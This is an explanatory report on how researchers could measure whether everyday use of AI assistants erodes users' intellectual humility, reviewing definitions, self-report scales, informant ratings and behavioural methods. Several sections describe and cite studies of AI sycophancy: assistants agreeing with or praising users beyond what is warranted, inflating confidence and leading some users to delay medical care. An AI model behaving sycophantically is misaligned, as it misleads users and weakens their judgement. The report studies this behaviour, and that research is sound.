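# Measuring whether AI interactions erode users' intellectual humility over time

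## What would it mean for AI use to erode intellectual humility?

Intellectual humility is the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong and one's knowledge is limited. Philosophers discuss it as a virtue of the mind, and since the 2010s psychologists have tried to measure it, largely because it seems to go along with good thinking. People with more of it tend to judge and forecast more accurately and to be less susceptible to extremism and conspiracy beliefs, according to research summarised in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026).

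AI assistants such as ChatGPT often agree with the people who use them, and they answer almost any question in fluent prose. People who consult one every day may be reminded less often that they are wrong or don't know something, and researchers have begun to ask whether months of such use make people overconfident. To test this, researchers must define humility in a way they can measure and take care to distinguish a loss of humility from changes that resemble it.

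### Narrow and broad definitions

Intellectual humility has no agreed definition. In *Recent work on intellectual humility*, the philosopher Ballantyne describes a literature "in a state of conceptual disarray" and sorts its definitions into four families: willingness to reconsider one's attitudes, realistic assessment of oneself, low concern for one's own intellectual importance, and mixtures of these. The main choice in measuring humility is between a narrow definition and a broad one.

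On the narrow account, humility is a way of thinking about one's own beliefs. In *The Psychology of Intellectual Humility*, the psychologist Leary (2018) describes one version, in which a person recognises that a particular belief may be fallible and pays due attention to the limits of the evidence and of their own ability to weigh it. Broad accounts add some mixture of respect for other people's views, readiness to admit error, lack of defensiveness and love of truth. Cardiff University's *Intellectual humility* (2019), a blog post by a proponent of the broad account, bases humility on a healthy independence between intellect and ego, which lets a person accept being fallible without feeling threatened.

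The argument for a broad definition is that merely recognising one's limitations seems insufficient for humility. In *Intellectual Humility*, Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015) imagine a student who concedes that he cannot do mathematics, follow elementary logic or construct an essay, but does not care. He recognises his limitations but does not own them, and on their account humility requires both. Owning a limitation means believing that one has it, admitting it when appropriate, taking it seriously, and regretting it without hostility. Their definition does not require love of truth, so a manager who cultivates all these habits to win promotion is still humble, though they would not count his humility as an intellectual virtue.

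Leary gives three reasons for leaving the extra features out of the definition. They obscure the one feature on which nearly all researchers agree. They also make scores ambiguous, since a person who knows he is fallible but has little regard for others can get the same total as someone with the opposite profile. And they make some findings circular, because if respect for opponents is part of the definition, researchers cannot discover that humility leads to respect.

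The second reason matters especially for research on AI. If six months with an assistant made people more courteous towards other views but less aware that their own might be mistaken, a combined score might not change. It therefore makes sense to treat recognition of one's limits as the core of intellectual humility and to measure respect for others separately. Ballantyne also argues that humility concerns how a person handles evidence, and that its social effects are consequences of it rather than part of it. This argument suits the case of someone alone with a chatbot.

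### Certainty, calibration and deference

Intellectually humble people are often less certain of their beliefs. *Cognitive and Interpersonal Features of Intellectual Humility* (Leary, Diebels and colleagues, 2017) found that participants high in humility were less sure that their religious beliefs were correct. But certainty is an imperfect proxy for humility, because the two don't always vary together.

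Suppose a traveller is 60% sure that the last train leaves at 23:10. She checks the timetable, sees 23:10, and becomes 95% sure. She is no less humble than before, because she based her new confidence on relevant evidence and would still check again if a friend mentioned engineering works. The same would be true if an AI assistant had shown her the timetable. There would be reason to suspect a loss of humility only if she dismissed her friend's warning or became 95% sure because of a compliment.

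A fall in certainty is not always an improvement either. In *Too humble for words*, the philosopher Levy (2023) discusses experiments that asked people to explain, step by step, how a policy they had a view on would achieve its goals. Most found that they understood it less well than they had thought, and in several of the studies their opinions then became more moderate, although one replication found no such shift. The experimenters welcomed this as a gain in humility. Levy objects that hardly anyone understands how vaccines work or how a vaccination programme runs, but expert testimony still justifies people in supporting vaccination, so failing to explain the mechanism gives them no reason to become less sure. Levy also concludes that there is too much humility. That is more contestable, because one could equally blame people's arrogance in assuming that their own understanding justified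 the belief.

The change in those experiments was in attitude extremity, the distance of an opinion from the midpoint of a scale. This differs from attitude certainty, which is how sure a person is of the opinion, wherever it falls on the scale. One voter can be lukewarm about a carbon tax and quite sure that this is the right position, while another strongly supports the tax but suspects she has missed something.

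Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Some definitions of humility come close to this. In *Intellectual Humility*, Church and Barrett define humility as the virtue of accurately tracking how well founded one's beliefs are. Leary reports evidence that humility and calibration are related. Humbler participants were less confident in their wrong answers but not in their right ones. However, Whitcomb and colleagues describe a man who assesses his beliefs accurately but is not humble. He knows that his opinions on current affairs are unjustified, yet he keeps making pronouncements and bristles when anyone questions him.

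Low self-esteem also differs from intellectual humility. Someone whose family belittled her throughout childhood may underrate her talents for life, which Whitcomb and colleagues describe as a lack of proper pride. Leary distinguishes the two by the reason for the doubt. A humble person holds a belief tentatively because the evidence might be flawed or incomplete, while a general lack of self-confidence involves no such judgement about evidence.

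Deferring to someone better equipped to answer a question is often what a humble person would do. But it can also be servility, which *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate* describes as uncritical, reflexive agreement. The same is true of deferring to AI. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) ties justified deference to conditions such as demonstrated reliability in the relevant domain and openness about limitations, and treats deferring to a system that doesn't meet them as irrational.

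### Occasions, topics and stable tendencies

A person's humility varies from one occasion to the next. Psychologists call how someone thinks on a given occasion a state, and the person's stable tendency across occasions a trait. Leary sees no conflict between the two, because calling humility a trait implies some consistency, not that people never change.

Humility also varies by subject. People can be modest about most things and arrogant about one, or the reverse. General humility concerns one's beliefs as a whole, while topic-specific humility concerns a single issue. *Holding specific views with humility* introduced a separate scale for the topic-specific kind. Ballantyne proposes a level in between, covering a whole domain such as biology.

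These distinctions affect where we should expect erosion. Someone who talks to an assistant every evening about a dispute with a sibling might become less humble about that dispute without becoming less humble in general. A study that measured only general humility would miss this change. General humility is also hard to shift. In Mahjabin and Baten's control group, whose members had an unrelated conversation, scores before and after correlated at 0.90. But in the same experiment, a structured dialogue with an AI, designed to make people examine their assumptions, raised general humility, so the effect of AI use on humility must depend partly on how the AI behaves.

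### Sycophancy, and why single replies are not enough

Researchers worry most about sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or praise the user more than is warranted. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a popular definition concerns answers that match the user's beliefs instead of truthful ones. This definition works for arithmetic, as in an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) in which a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5. A model that agrees with this user is being sycophantic, whereas agreeing with a user who said 6 would be genuine agreement. Exaggerated praise is a separate behaviour, which can accompany a right answer as easily as a wrong one.

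Many questions people bring to assistants have no established correct answer. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, point out that researchers have therefore also counted a model as sycophantic when it endorses what a user did in a quarrel, supports the user's existing politics, or fails to question how the user framed a request for advice. For such cases, *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) drops the requirement that the user be factually wrong. Its test is whether affirming the user interferes with independent judgement or needed correction. Warmth, politeness and genuine agreement do not count as sycophancy by themselves.

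Developers train assistants partly on ratings of individual replies, and many safety tests also score replies one at a time. Suppose a user describes a disagreement with a colleague, and the assistant replies that the user's reading of events is understandable. The user gets similar replies on eighty other evenings, about other colleagues, and stops asking friends who might have disagreed. A rater would have no reason to object to any single reply, and the effect, if there is one, comes from the series. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluating single sessions under-detects such harms, including the entrenchment of beliefs through repeated small nudges. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, call the broader fault "alignment myopia", the assumption that what users prefer in the moment is a good guide to what benefits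 them over time.

Humility is a property of the user, so reading the assistant's replies cannot measure it. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) notes that human outcomes depend on the user, the context and the course of the interaction, which a score for an isolated response leaves out.

None of this proves that effects accumulate. People might get used to constant agreement and discount it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) studied persistence and unaided performance in experiments with only brief exposure to AI, and it leaves open whether the effects grow or fade with daily use.

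### Erosion as a comparison

AI use erodes intellectual humility if repeated use leaves people less intellectually humble than they would have been without it. This definition follows the approach of *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes treating a language model as an intervention and measuring its effects on people with the tools of the behavioural sciences.

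Let H₁ be a person's humility after some months of AI use, and H₀ the humility the same person would have had on the same date without it. The effect on that person is H₁ − H₀, and erosion means this effect is negative on average across users. Nobody can observe both H₁ and H₀ for one person, so researchers randomly assign people to use an assistant or not, and use the second group's average humility to estimate the first group's average H₀.

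Comparing users' scores before and after they use AI does not show how much AI changed them, which is why a comparison group is needed. If users' average score on a seven-point scale drops from 5.2 to 5.0, and the comparison group's does too, AI did not cause the drop. If the comparison group instead rises from 5.2 to 5.3, the erosion is 0.3 points, more than the 0.2-point drop in users' scores. Scores can also change because people have thought more about an issue. Leary cites research in which doing so made people surer that they were right, whether they were or not. Someone who grows surer of their views on immigration after a winter of discussing it with a chatbot might have become just as sure by reading about it.

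The meaning of "without that use" depends on the comparison group. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides, a challenging one that questioned the user's views, or no AI. Comparing the sycophantic assistant with the neutral one isolates the effect of agreement. Comparing it with no AI also includes the other effects of the conversations, such as the effect of spending time talking a problem through.

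### Three changes that could follow

The most familiar worry is that an assistant endorses what users already think, and they grow surer of it without having learned anything that supports it. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on how AI affects people's sense of self, describes a related case in which conversational agents for reflecting on one's health led users to overestimate their ability to diagnose themselves and to delay getting medical help.

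People may also become more confident in answers they took from an AI on questions where they had no view of their own. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. The researchers deliberately used a weak model and hard questions that it nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a later experiment with no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers was 28% without AI and 10% with it. Because of the choice of model and questions, the result does not show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. With a reliable assistant,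 much of the extra confidence would be justified. The experiments also did not test whether people remain more willing to answer when they no longer have the AI, which erosion would require.

The remaining possibility is that people come to distrust themselves and defer to the machine. In *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), 302 people wrote an essay with an AI model and rated themselves after each exchange. Their confidence that they could do the task alone generally fell during the session, and their trust in the model rose. No one wrote without the model for comparison, so some of the decline in confidence may reflect the difficulty of the essay. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, participants who depended on chatbots commonly reported questioning their own abilities.

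On a questionnaire, this last change could look like a gain in humility. Leary says humble people typically agree with statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong". Someone who has stopped trusting their own judgement will agree too, perhaps more strongly than before. Whitcomb and colleagues place the humble person between the arrogant person, who is oblivious to his limitations, and the servile person, who sees little else. A researcher cannot distinguish the humble from the servile with a scale that only counts admissions of fallibility. The researcher would also need to know whether the person doubts what the AI says, and whether they keep a well-founded belief when the AI contradicts it.

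Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average score. If an assistant made half its users more confident in themselves and led the other half to doubt everything except the assistant, their average humility score might not change.

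## What do intellectual humility questionnaires measure?

Most researchers measure intellectual humility by asking people how far they agree with a list of statements about themselves. According to the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, the term came into use in the 2010s, and researchers developed several definitions and measures at the same time. The resulting scales cover different things under the same name, so an effect of AI use could appear on one scale and not on another.

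Researchers usually report two kinds of reliability for a scale. Cronbach's alpha shows how closely people's answers to the different items agree. It normally lies between 0 and 1, and 0.70 is a common minimum. The retest correlation is high if people who score above others on one occasion do so again on a second. A reliable scale may still measure the wrong thing, so researchers also check its validity by testing whether scores go up with related traits, such as open-mindedness, and whether they are unrelated to the wish to make a good impression (social desirability).

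### A narrow scale and a broad one

Leary and colleagues designed the six-item General Intellectual Humility Scale to measure only the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong. Respondents rate statements such as "I question my own opinions, positions, and viewpoints because they could be wrong" from 1 ("not at all like me") to 5 ("very much like me"). In two online samples of about 200 people each, the average rating was just under 3.9.

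Alpha was 0.82 and 0.73 in those samples, and 0.77 among 698 German adults in Knöchelmann, Kemmer and Cohrs (2026), *Intellectual Humility: Validation and Comparison of Four Self-Report Scales in the German Context*. The evidence for validity is fairly good. Humbler people scored lower on two measures of dogmatism (correlations of −0.49 and −0.20), and humility scores were almost unrelated to social desirability (0.03).

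Even this scale is broader than its definition. Only two of its six statements are about possibly being wrong. Two are about changing one's mind in response to evidence, and the other two are about valuing different opinions and enjoying information that contradicts what one thinks. A user who grew surer of her own views but came to enjoy hearing other views from an assistant could keep the same average score. Agreeing with any of the six statements also raises the score, so a respondent who tends to agree with statements regardless of their content will look humble.

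In *The Development and Validation of the Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale*, Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse (2016) set out to measure intellectual humility more broadly. They define it as being aware of one's fallibility without feeling threatened by it. They reasoned that people with this awareness will also respect other views, be willing to revise their own, and not take disagreement personally. Respondents rate 22 statements, grouped into four subscales, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). For half the statements, agreement indicates a lack of humility, so researchers reverse the score, counting a 5 as a 1, before adding up the items.

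The total score's internal consistency (alpha) ranged from 0.82 to 0.88 across four samples. Its retest correlation was 0.75 after one month among 137 students and 0.70 after three months among 40 other adults. Total scores correlated at 0.56 with a measure of open-minded thinking and at 0.22 with social desirability. They were unrelated to low self-regard, which suggests that people don't score high merely by thinking little of themselves.

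The total score can hide a change that matters for research on AI. Suppose a woman uses an assistant every day for six months, and it presents opposing views courteously but usually concludes that she is right. She becomes more respectful of people who disagree with her but less inclined to think that they might know better. These changes may offset each other in her total score.

| Subscale (possible range) | Sample statement | Start | After six months |
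|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of intellect and ego (5–25) | "When someone contradicts my most important beliefs, it feels like a personal attack" (reversed) | 18 | 18 |
| Openness to revising one's viewpoint (5–25) | "I am willing to change my opinions on the basis of compelling reason" | 20 | 20 |
| Respect for others' viewpoints (6–30) | "I am willing to hear others out, even if I disagree with them" | 24 | 27 |
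| Lack of intellectual overconfidence (6–30) | "My ideas are usually better than other people's ideas" (reversed) | 20 | 17 |
| Total (22–110) | | 82 | 82 |

Her total is 82 both times, which was also the average in the largest of Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse's samples. But neither change is small. The standard deviation in that sample was 2.8 points for respect and 3.7 for lack of overconfidence, so her respect score rose by about 1.1 standard deviations and her lack of overconfidence score fell by about 0.8. A group's average total could also stay the same while its averages on these two subscales moved in opposite directions.

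Reporting the subscales separately would reveal the change, but they are less stable than the total. Their retest correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.76, and Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse concluded that these results support using the full score. The full score is a reasonable choice for ranking people, but it can hide the effect that researchers on AI are looking for.

Leary and colleagues also object that the total score mostly reflects respect for others. In the statistical model behind the scale, the overall humility factor was tied very closely to respect (a loading of 0.99) and only weakly to lack of overconfidence (0.26). The objection is weaker for the score researchers actually use, because it is a simple sum of the items and ignores those loadings. In the German data, this sum correlated at 0.74 with respect and 0.65 with lack of overconfidence, although each correlation is partly inflated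 because the sum includes that subscale's own items.

The overconfidence subscale also measures more than whether people think they could be wrong. Only one of its six statements is about whether a belief could be wrong, and people who agree with it think the beliefs they are most confident in are very unlikely to be mistaken. The other five are about how respondents' ideas compare with other people's and whether they listen to other people. One of these is about relying on one's own knowledge instead of turning to others for expertise. It is unclear how someone who now asks a chatbot instead of colleagues should respond to it.

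### Servility and reactions to correction

Servile people can agree with every statement on the General scale. *Finding middle ground between intellectual arrogance and intellectual servility* (Haggard, Rowatt and colleagues, 2018) presents a scale intended to exclude them. The scale follows the view of team members Whitcomb, Battaly and their co-authors that humility means owning one's limitations.

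Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 to 9. Four are about owning one's limitations, such as "I am quick to acknowledge my intellectual limitations." Four are about discomfort with them, such as "I focus on my intellectual weaknesses too much," and agreeing with these lowers the score. The last four are about love of learning. Internal consistency (alpha) was between 0.85 and 0.87. In a sample of 322 adults, the retest correlation was 0.75 over five months, a longer interval than Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse tested.

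High scorers were more assertive (0.43) and prouder of their real achievements (0.41), whereas the General and Comprehensive scales had almost no correlation with either. This fits the aim of excluding servile people. But high scorers also tended to hold an unrealistically favourable view of themselves (0.49), and most of that correlation came from the discomfort items. Humble people may simply be at ease with themselves, but some respondents may feel no discomfort about their limitations because they don't believe they have many.

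An arrogant person who never thinks about what he doesn't know can truthfully report no discomfort about it and get full marks on four of the twelve items. A servile person loses points on those items but may gain points for admitting limitations. If the average total fell among AI users, a researcher would have to look at the subscales to find out whether users had become less willing to admit their limitations or more troubled by them. Whitcomb and colleagues allowed that a manager could be humble merely to win promotion, but he would lose points on the love-of-learning items for not caring about truth.

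Alfano, Iurino and colleagues (2017), in *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility*, started from the disagreement among definitions. They wrote 52 statements, aiming for each to fit at least one published account, and used the pattern of people's answers to group them. Some groups seemed peripheral, including one about taking credit for other people's ideas, and the team dropped them. The final version has 22 statements, rated from 1 to 7, and covers four dimensions:

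- open-mindedness, as opposed to arrogance
- intellectual modesty, as opposed to vanity ("I like to be the smartest person in the room," reversed)
- corrigibility, as opposed to fragility ("I appreciate being corrected when I make a mistake")
- engagement, as opposed to boredom with unfamiliar ideas

In the German study, a 23-item version had an alpha of 0.81 overall, but only 0.63 to 0.74 for the separate dimensions. Alfano and colleagues also asked people who knew the participants to rate them. These ratings correlated with participants' own at 0.47 for modesty and between 0.28 and 0.34 for the other dimensions. Modest people were less narcissistic (−0.40), and open-minded people were slightly less likely to claim familiarity with made-up people and concepts (−0.16). Social desirability is more of a problem here than for the General scale, because it correlates with some dimensions at up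 to 0.40.

This scale would suit a study of whether constant agreement from an assistant makes people touchy about being corrected. It is less suited to measuring the core of humility, since none of the 22 statements is about whether the respondent's beliefs might be wrong. The open-mindedness items also distinguish poorly between people at the top of the range, and participants who had been rated by acquaintances gave themselves an average of 5.8 out of 7. That would be a serious problem for researchers trying to raise humility. It matters less for detecting erosion, because scores have room to fall, but a very open-minded person could lose some humility before her score fell.

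### Humility about a single topic

All these scales concern people's views in general, but Hoyle and colleagues' Specific Intellectual Humility Scale, introduced in *Holding specific views with humility*, concerns one issue at a time. Researchers insert the topic into nine statements, such as "I recognize that my views about gun control are based on limited evidence." The scale uses a narrow definition of intellectual humility, and all its statements are about the respondent's own views, not respect for other people.

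Knöchelmann and colleagues report alphas of 0.88 to 0.93 for the original nine items and 0.77 to 0.86 for a three-item version. Participants in their own study chose one of three German policy disputes, over gendered language, rent caps and building single-family houses. The short and long versions correlated at 0.92, so a researcher asking about several topics loses little by using three items for each.

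Specific humility was only modestly related to general humility, with a correlation of 0.31 in Germany and between 0.24 and 0.63 across topics in the original research. The Specific scale was the best of the four at predicting whether people felt less hostile towards those on the other side of the dispute, even after the researchers accounted for traits such as openness. This makes it a good choice for studying someone who repeatedly discusses one subject with an assistant.

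A drop in scores on this scale is hard to interpret, though. A man who knows little about rent caps might spend a month reading good studies of them that an assistant found for him. He should then agree less with the item saying that his views rest on limited evidence, because they no longer do. But his answer could change in the same way if the assistant had spent the month telling him how perceptive he was. Another item asks respondents whether their views on the topic are just as likely to be wrong as other views, and someone with strong evidence for a belief should disagree. Researchers would need to know what each person had learned before they could call a lower score erosion.

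### Different constructs under one name

The choice of scale would matter little if they all measured the same trait, and there is some evidence that they do. Haggard and colleagues gave 612 people the Limitations-Owning, General and Comprehensive scales and one from Biola University. A single underlying factor accounted for 67% of the variance in the four scores, so they concluded that all four scales measure the same construct.

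The German comparison suggests more caution, because the General and Comprehensive scales correlated at 0.47, so differences in one account for about 22% of the differences in the other. The General scale and Alfano and colleagues' scale correlated at 0.37. Measurement error lowers these correlations, and adjusting for it raised them to 0.71 and 0.48. Even then, a person's score on one scale only imperfectly predicts their score on another.

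A more basic problem for AI research is that these correlations compare different people at one time, so they don't show that whatever changes one score will also change the others. Taller people tend to weigh more, but a diet changes only their weight. Similarly, people who respect other views may also tend to doubt their own, but an assistant could still increase their respect while reducing their doubt.

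*Consolidating the measurement of intellectual humility* reports ten studies, with 5,922 participants, in which researchers analysed ten existing scales and combined them into a single inventory, the Collected Intergroup Intellectual Humility scale. It has five dimensions: open-mindedness, a sense of intellectual superiority, defensiveness, arrogance, and a tendency to criticise one's own group. Scores helped predict whether people rejected fake news and unwarranted conspiracy theories, and how they revised their beliefs after learning what others thought.

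The inventory adds a distinction the older scales lack, because willingness to criticise oneself turned out to be separate from willingness to criticise one's own side. An assistant that echoes a user's politics might affect only the second. But pooling the scales also removed direct questions about whether the respondent's beliefs could be wrong. None appears among the 25 items, five for each dimension, listed in Beautiful Minds' newsletter article *What's the Best Measure of Intellectual Humility?* The labels are also an uncertain guide to the content, since the items for "sense of intellectual superiority" include "I don't really enjoy gaining knowledge," which sounds more like indifference. A researcher studying the narrow kind of humility would find less of it here than in the six-item General scale.

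Research on well-being gives the strongest reason for keeping the parts of humility separate. *Metacognitive and Interpersonal Intellectual Humility Are Asymmetrically Associated with Well-Being* (Prinzing, Bowes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes metacognitive humility, appreciating the limits of one's own knowledge, from interpersonal humility, appreciating what other people know. The study measured the first with statements such as the General scale's item about questioning one's opinions, and the second with statements such as "I am willing to learn from others."

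*Two forms of intellectual humility have opposite links to mental health* (Dolan, 2026) reports that among 400 American adults, those higher in interpersonal humility had more pleasant feelings, a stronger sense of meaning, and fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety. Those higher in metacognitive humility showed the reverse on every measure. The researchers then surveyed 2,526 students at 14 colleges four times over two years. When a student's interpersonal humility rose above its usual level, their sense of meaning tended to rise and their depression to fall. When a student's metacognitive humility was higher than usual, their depression and anxiety tended to be higher too.

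A combined score would have hidden these opposite patterns. The study was observational, so it doesn't show that doubting their beliefs makes people unhappy. Depression may instead make people dwell on their intellectual faults, in which case mood could affect the scores in a study of AI. If talking to a friendly assistant cheered lonely users up, they might report questioning their opinions less, even if the assistant had never agreed with those opinions. Researchers could check for this by also measuring mood.

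### Which scale would register which effect?

The table below predicts how scores on the five main scales would respond to two of the changes that AI use could produce. The predictions are based on the wording of the items, not on experimental results.

| Scale | Users grow surer of their own views | Users distrust themselves and defer to AI |
|---|---|---|
| General | Score falls, if the change extends beyond one topic | Score may rise and look like a gain in humility |
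| Comprehensive | Overconfidence subscale falls, but the total may not | Overconfidence subscale may improve while users feel more threatened by disagreement |
| Limitations-Owning | Ownership subscale falls | Discomfort increases, which lowers the total |
| Alfano and colleagues' | Score falls if users also become dismissive or resent correction | Unclear, since a deferential user may welcome correction or feel humiliated by it |
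| Specific | Score falls on the chosen topic, but it can also fall after real learning | Score may rise on the chosen topic |

None of the five scales would be much use for detecting a third possibility, that people become confident in answers they took from an AI on questions where they had no view before. The Specific scale comes closest, but researchers would have to guess the topics in advance. The scales also don't measure whether people doubt what an AI tells them. Someone who is appropriately modest about her own opinions could accept everything a chatbot says without her answers showing it.

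No single scale covers both columns well. A study could combine the General scale with the Comprehensive scale's respect items, the Limitations-Owning scale's discomfort items, and the three-item Specific scale for a topic that users often discuss. The combination would have 19 items, fewer than the Comprehensive scale alone. The researchers would need to report the parts separately instead of adding them up.

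It is unclear whether any of these scales would respond to a change over months. Researchers developed them mainly to compare people with one another. They treated humility as a lasting disposition, and counted it in a scale's favour if people's scores stayed in much the same order on retesting. But a high retest correlation doesn't rule out change, since the correlation would be perfect even if every user lost exactly three points. The two-year student study also found that a person's answers rise and fall with their mood.

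The wording of some items is a bigger obstacle. One statement on the Comprehensive scale is that, when shown to be wrong, "I have at times changed opinions that were important to me." Someone who has done this once can always truthfully agree, even if she later becomes stubborn. Other items are about what people "usually" do or how they tend to feel when others disagree with them. A person who has spent months talking mostly to an agreeable assistant may have had few recent disagreements and will probably answer from memories of earlier ones.

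Researchers can avoid some of this by asking about the past week or a particular recent disagreement, for instance whether the person looked for reasons they might be wrong. These answers can change more easily, but they also depend on what happened that week. A user who had no disagreements would have little to report, so researchers would need to ask several times before treating a low score as a loss of humility.

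## How can humility be measured without asking people to rate themselves?

Questionnaires work only if people know how humble they are, and people who lack humility may not know that they lack it. *Contrasting self-report and consensus ratings of intellectual humility and arrogance* (Meagher, Latendresse, Rowatt and colleagues, 2015) opens with an archbishop who told a newspaper, "Many people say I embarrass them with my humility." An arrogant person can believe that he welcomes correction, while a humble one remembers the times she refused to back down and gives herself a lower score. *Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior* (Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "humility paradox", because the highest scorers may be the least humble.

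Self-ratings could hide a loss of humility if people overrate themselves more as they become less humble. Suppose months of praise from an assistant make a user worse at noticing their mistakes. They still think of themselves as fair-minded and remember hardly any recent errors that would make them doubt it, so they might give themselves the same score as before, or a higher one. A fixed bias would do little harm to a study of AI. If everyone rated themselves half a point too high, the difference between AI users and a comparison group would stay the same.

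### How well do people know their own humility?

Meagher and colleagues asked 103 students who had worked in 23 teams for a semester to rate themselves and their teammates on four items, such as "Can learn from others." After adjustment for measurement error, self-ratings and team ratings of humility correlated at only 0.21, which was not statistically significant. The correlation for arrogance was 0.39.

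Students who called themselves humble also tended to flatter themselves. They rated themselves as more competent (0.42), better leaders (0.38) and funnier (0.22), even after the researchers accounted for how their teammates saw them or for how generously they rated everyone. Humble people may really be more competent, but Meagher and colleagues see little reason to think they are funnier than their teammates realize. Students whose teammates considered them humble did not tend to flatter themselves.

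The four items were not an established scale, and one of them was "Is intellectually humble." Mahjabin and Baten argue that such direct questions invite socially desirable answers, and that established questionnaires avoid this by asking more indirectly. But Westbrook (2022), in *The Validity of the General Intellectual Humility Scale*, found a similar problem with one of the established questionnaires. Among 481 people, those who scored higher on the General scale had a larger "bias blind spot", the tendency to think oneself less biased than others. They were also no less likely to describe epistemically unwarranted beliefs as certainly true.

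Costello and colleagues (2023) questioned what the scales assess. According to *Developing intellectual humility*, a review led by Musholt (2026), they found that scores were not reliably related to calibration. This is a serious problem for the narrow definition of humility, since someone who recognises the limits of their knowledge should be less confident when they don't know the answer.

Two other studies support the scales. Prike, Holloway and Ecker (2024), in *Intellectual humility is associated with greater misinformation discernment and metacognitive insight*, asked 246 people to judge whether 60 news headlines, half of them true, were true or false, and then to choose whether to report or withhold each judgement. This choice separates insight from caution, because a cautious person withholds right and wrong judgements alike, while a person with insight withholds mainly the wrong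 ones. People with higher humility scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones and their own right judgements from wrong ones, but they were not more cautious overall.

*Intellectual Humility Links to Metacognitive Ability*, a survey of 999 Americans, found a similar result with a different task. Participants read summaries of made-up studies on renewable energy, answered questions about what the evidence showed, and rated their confidence. Those with higher humility scores were more accurate, and their confidence tracked their accuracy more closely, even after adjusting for accuracy. They were no less confident overall, so the survey does not support treating a rise in AI users' average confidence as a loss of humility.

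Part of the disagreement with Costello and colleagues may arise because the studies tested different skills. The headline and renewable-energy studies tested whether people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones, which even badly calibrated people may be able to do. For example, someone whose confidence is 20 points too high on every question may still be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

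Self-ratings therefore seem to partly reflect how people handle the limits of their knowledge, and partly self-flattery. But none of these studies tested whether a person's score falls when their humility does, so a study of AI needs at least one measure that doesn't depend on self-knowledge.

A single behavioral task can easily measure some other trait instead of humility. Mahjabin and Baten point out that someone who stays polite in an argument may be humble or may just dislike conflict, and that someone who looks for more information may be curious or anxious.

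### Ratings from people who know the user

To collect informant ratings, a researcher asks each participant to name a few people who know them, sends those people the scale's statements reworded in the third person, and averages the answers. The average is useful only if the informants broadly agree.

In their first study, Meagher and colleagues put unacquainted students into groups of three to five for about 20 minutes. The students each described a strength and a weakness, then brainstormed and solved exam problems together. Afterward, their ratings of each other's humility showed essentially no agreement. Differences between the people being rated accounted for less than 3% of the variation in humility ratings, compared with 27% for extraversion. Among the teams that had worked together for a semester, the figure was about 10% for humility, enough to show some agreement, and 26% for arrogance.

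People close to someone can probably judge that person's humility better than casual acquaintances can. Meagher and colleagues cite research on the broader trait of honesty and humility in which self-ratings correlated at 0.22 with ratings by casual acquaintances and at 0.60 with ratings by romantic partners. The higher correlation could mean that partners know each other better, or that they have come to share each other's flattering views of themselves.

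Informants also seem to judge humility largely by manners. The teams' ratings of humility and agreeableness correlated almost perfectly (0.98 after adjustment for measurement error), and the students they saw as arrogant tended to describe themselves as dominant and outgoing. Musholt and her co-authors note that an acquaintance can see whether someone admits mistakes or asks questions, but not whether they privately doubt their own beliefs.

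This limits what researchers could learn from informants about AI's effect on humility. A woman might become much surer of her views in private conversations with an assistant but remain as pleasant as ever at dinner. Her partner could still notice some changes, such as that she no longer asks what he thinks. If informants did not know which kind of assistant the participant was using, their own opinions about AI could have less influence on their ratings.

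### Questions about a recent disagreement

Rudnev and colleagues still used self-report, but asked people about particular disagreements instead of their general tendencies. To respond to "I am willing to change my mind", a person has to remember many disagreements, judge how they behaved in each and average the results, which hardly anyone can do. Remembering what they did in one argument last week is easier.

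In one method, people recall three recent disagreements: one of their own choosing, one in which they were wrong, and one in which they were right. Questions such as who it was with and when it happened help them remember each one. The interviewer then goes through six behaviours related to humility, asking first whether the person did each one and then to what degree, such as a little or very much. The yes-or-no format also suits people unused to rating scales. Researchers tested the method on 633 English- and Spanish-speaking North Americans and 2,567 adults in 136 Honduran villages.

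Differences between one person's disagreements accounted for 74% to 81% of the variation in answers, and differences between people accounted for the rest. How humbly people behaved depended on whether they had been right or wrong and on the other person's status. A single disagreement is therefore a poor guide to how humble someone usually is. If a quarter of the variation is between people and disagreements are treated as interchangeable, an average over three disagreements has a reliability of only about 0.5, and reaching 0.75 would take nine.

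The method suits research on AI because researchers could add a disagreement with the assistant to the list. Musholt's review also cites evidence that people answer questions about specific situations with less bias than questions about themselves in general.

But the answers are still self-reports, and one prompt asks people to recall a disagreement in which they were wrong, which they can do only if they noticed that they were wrong. A user who cannot recall one may have lost some humility, or may have had few arguments that month. Researchers could record how many people in each group cannot recall one, since a growing difference between AI users and the comparison group would itself be informative.

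### Overclaiming tests

An overclaiming test detects when people claim knowledge they cannot have. Participants mark the names or terms they know on a list that includes some the researchers invented. The invented items are needed because claiming to know a real one may reflect either knowledge or bravado.

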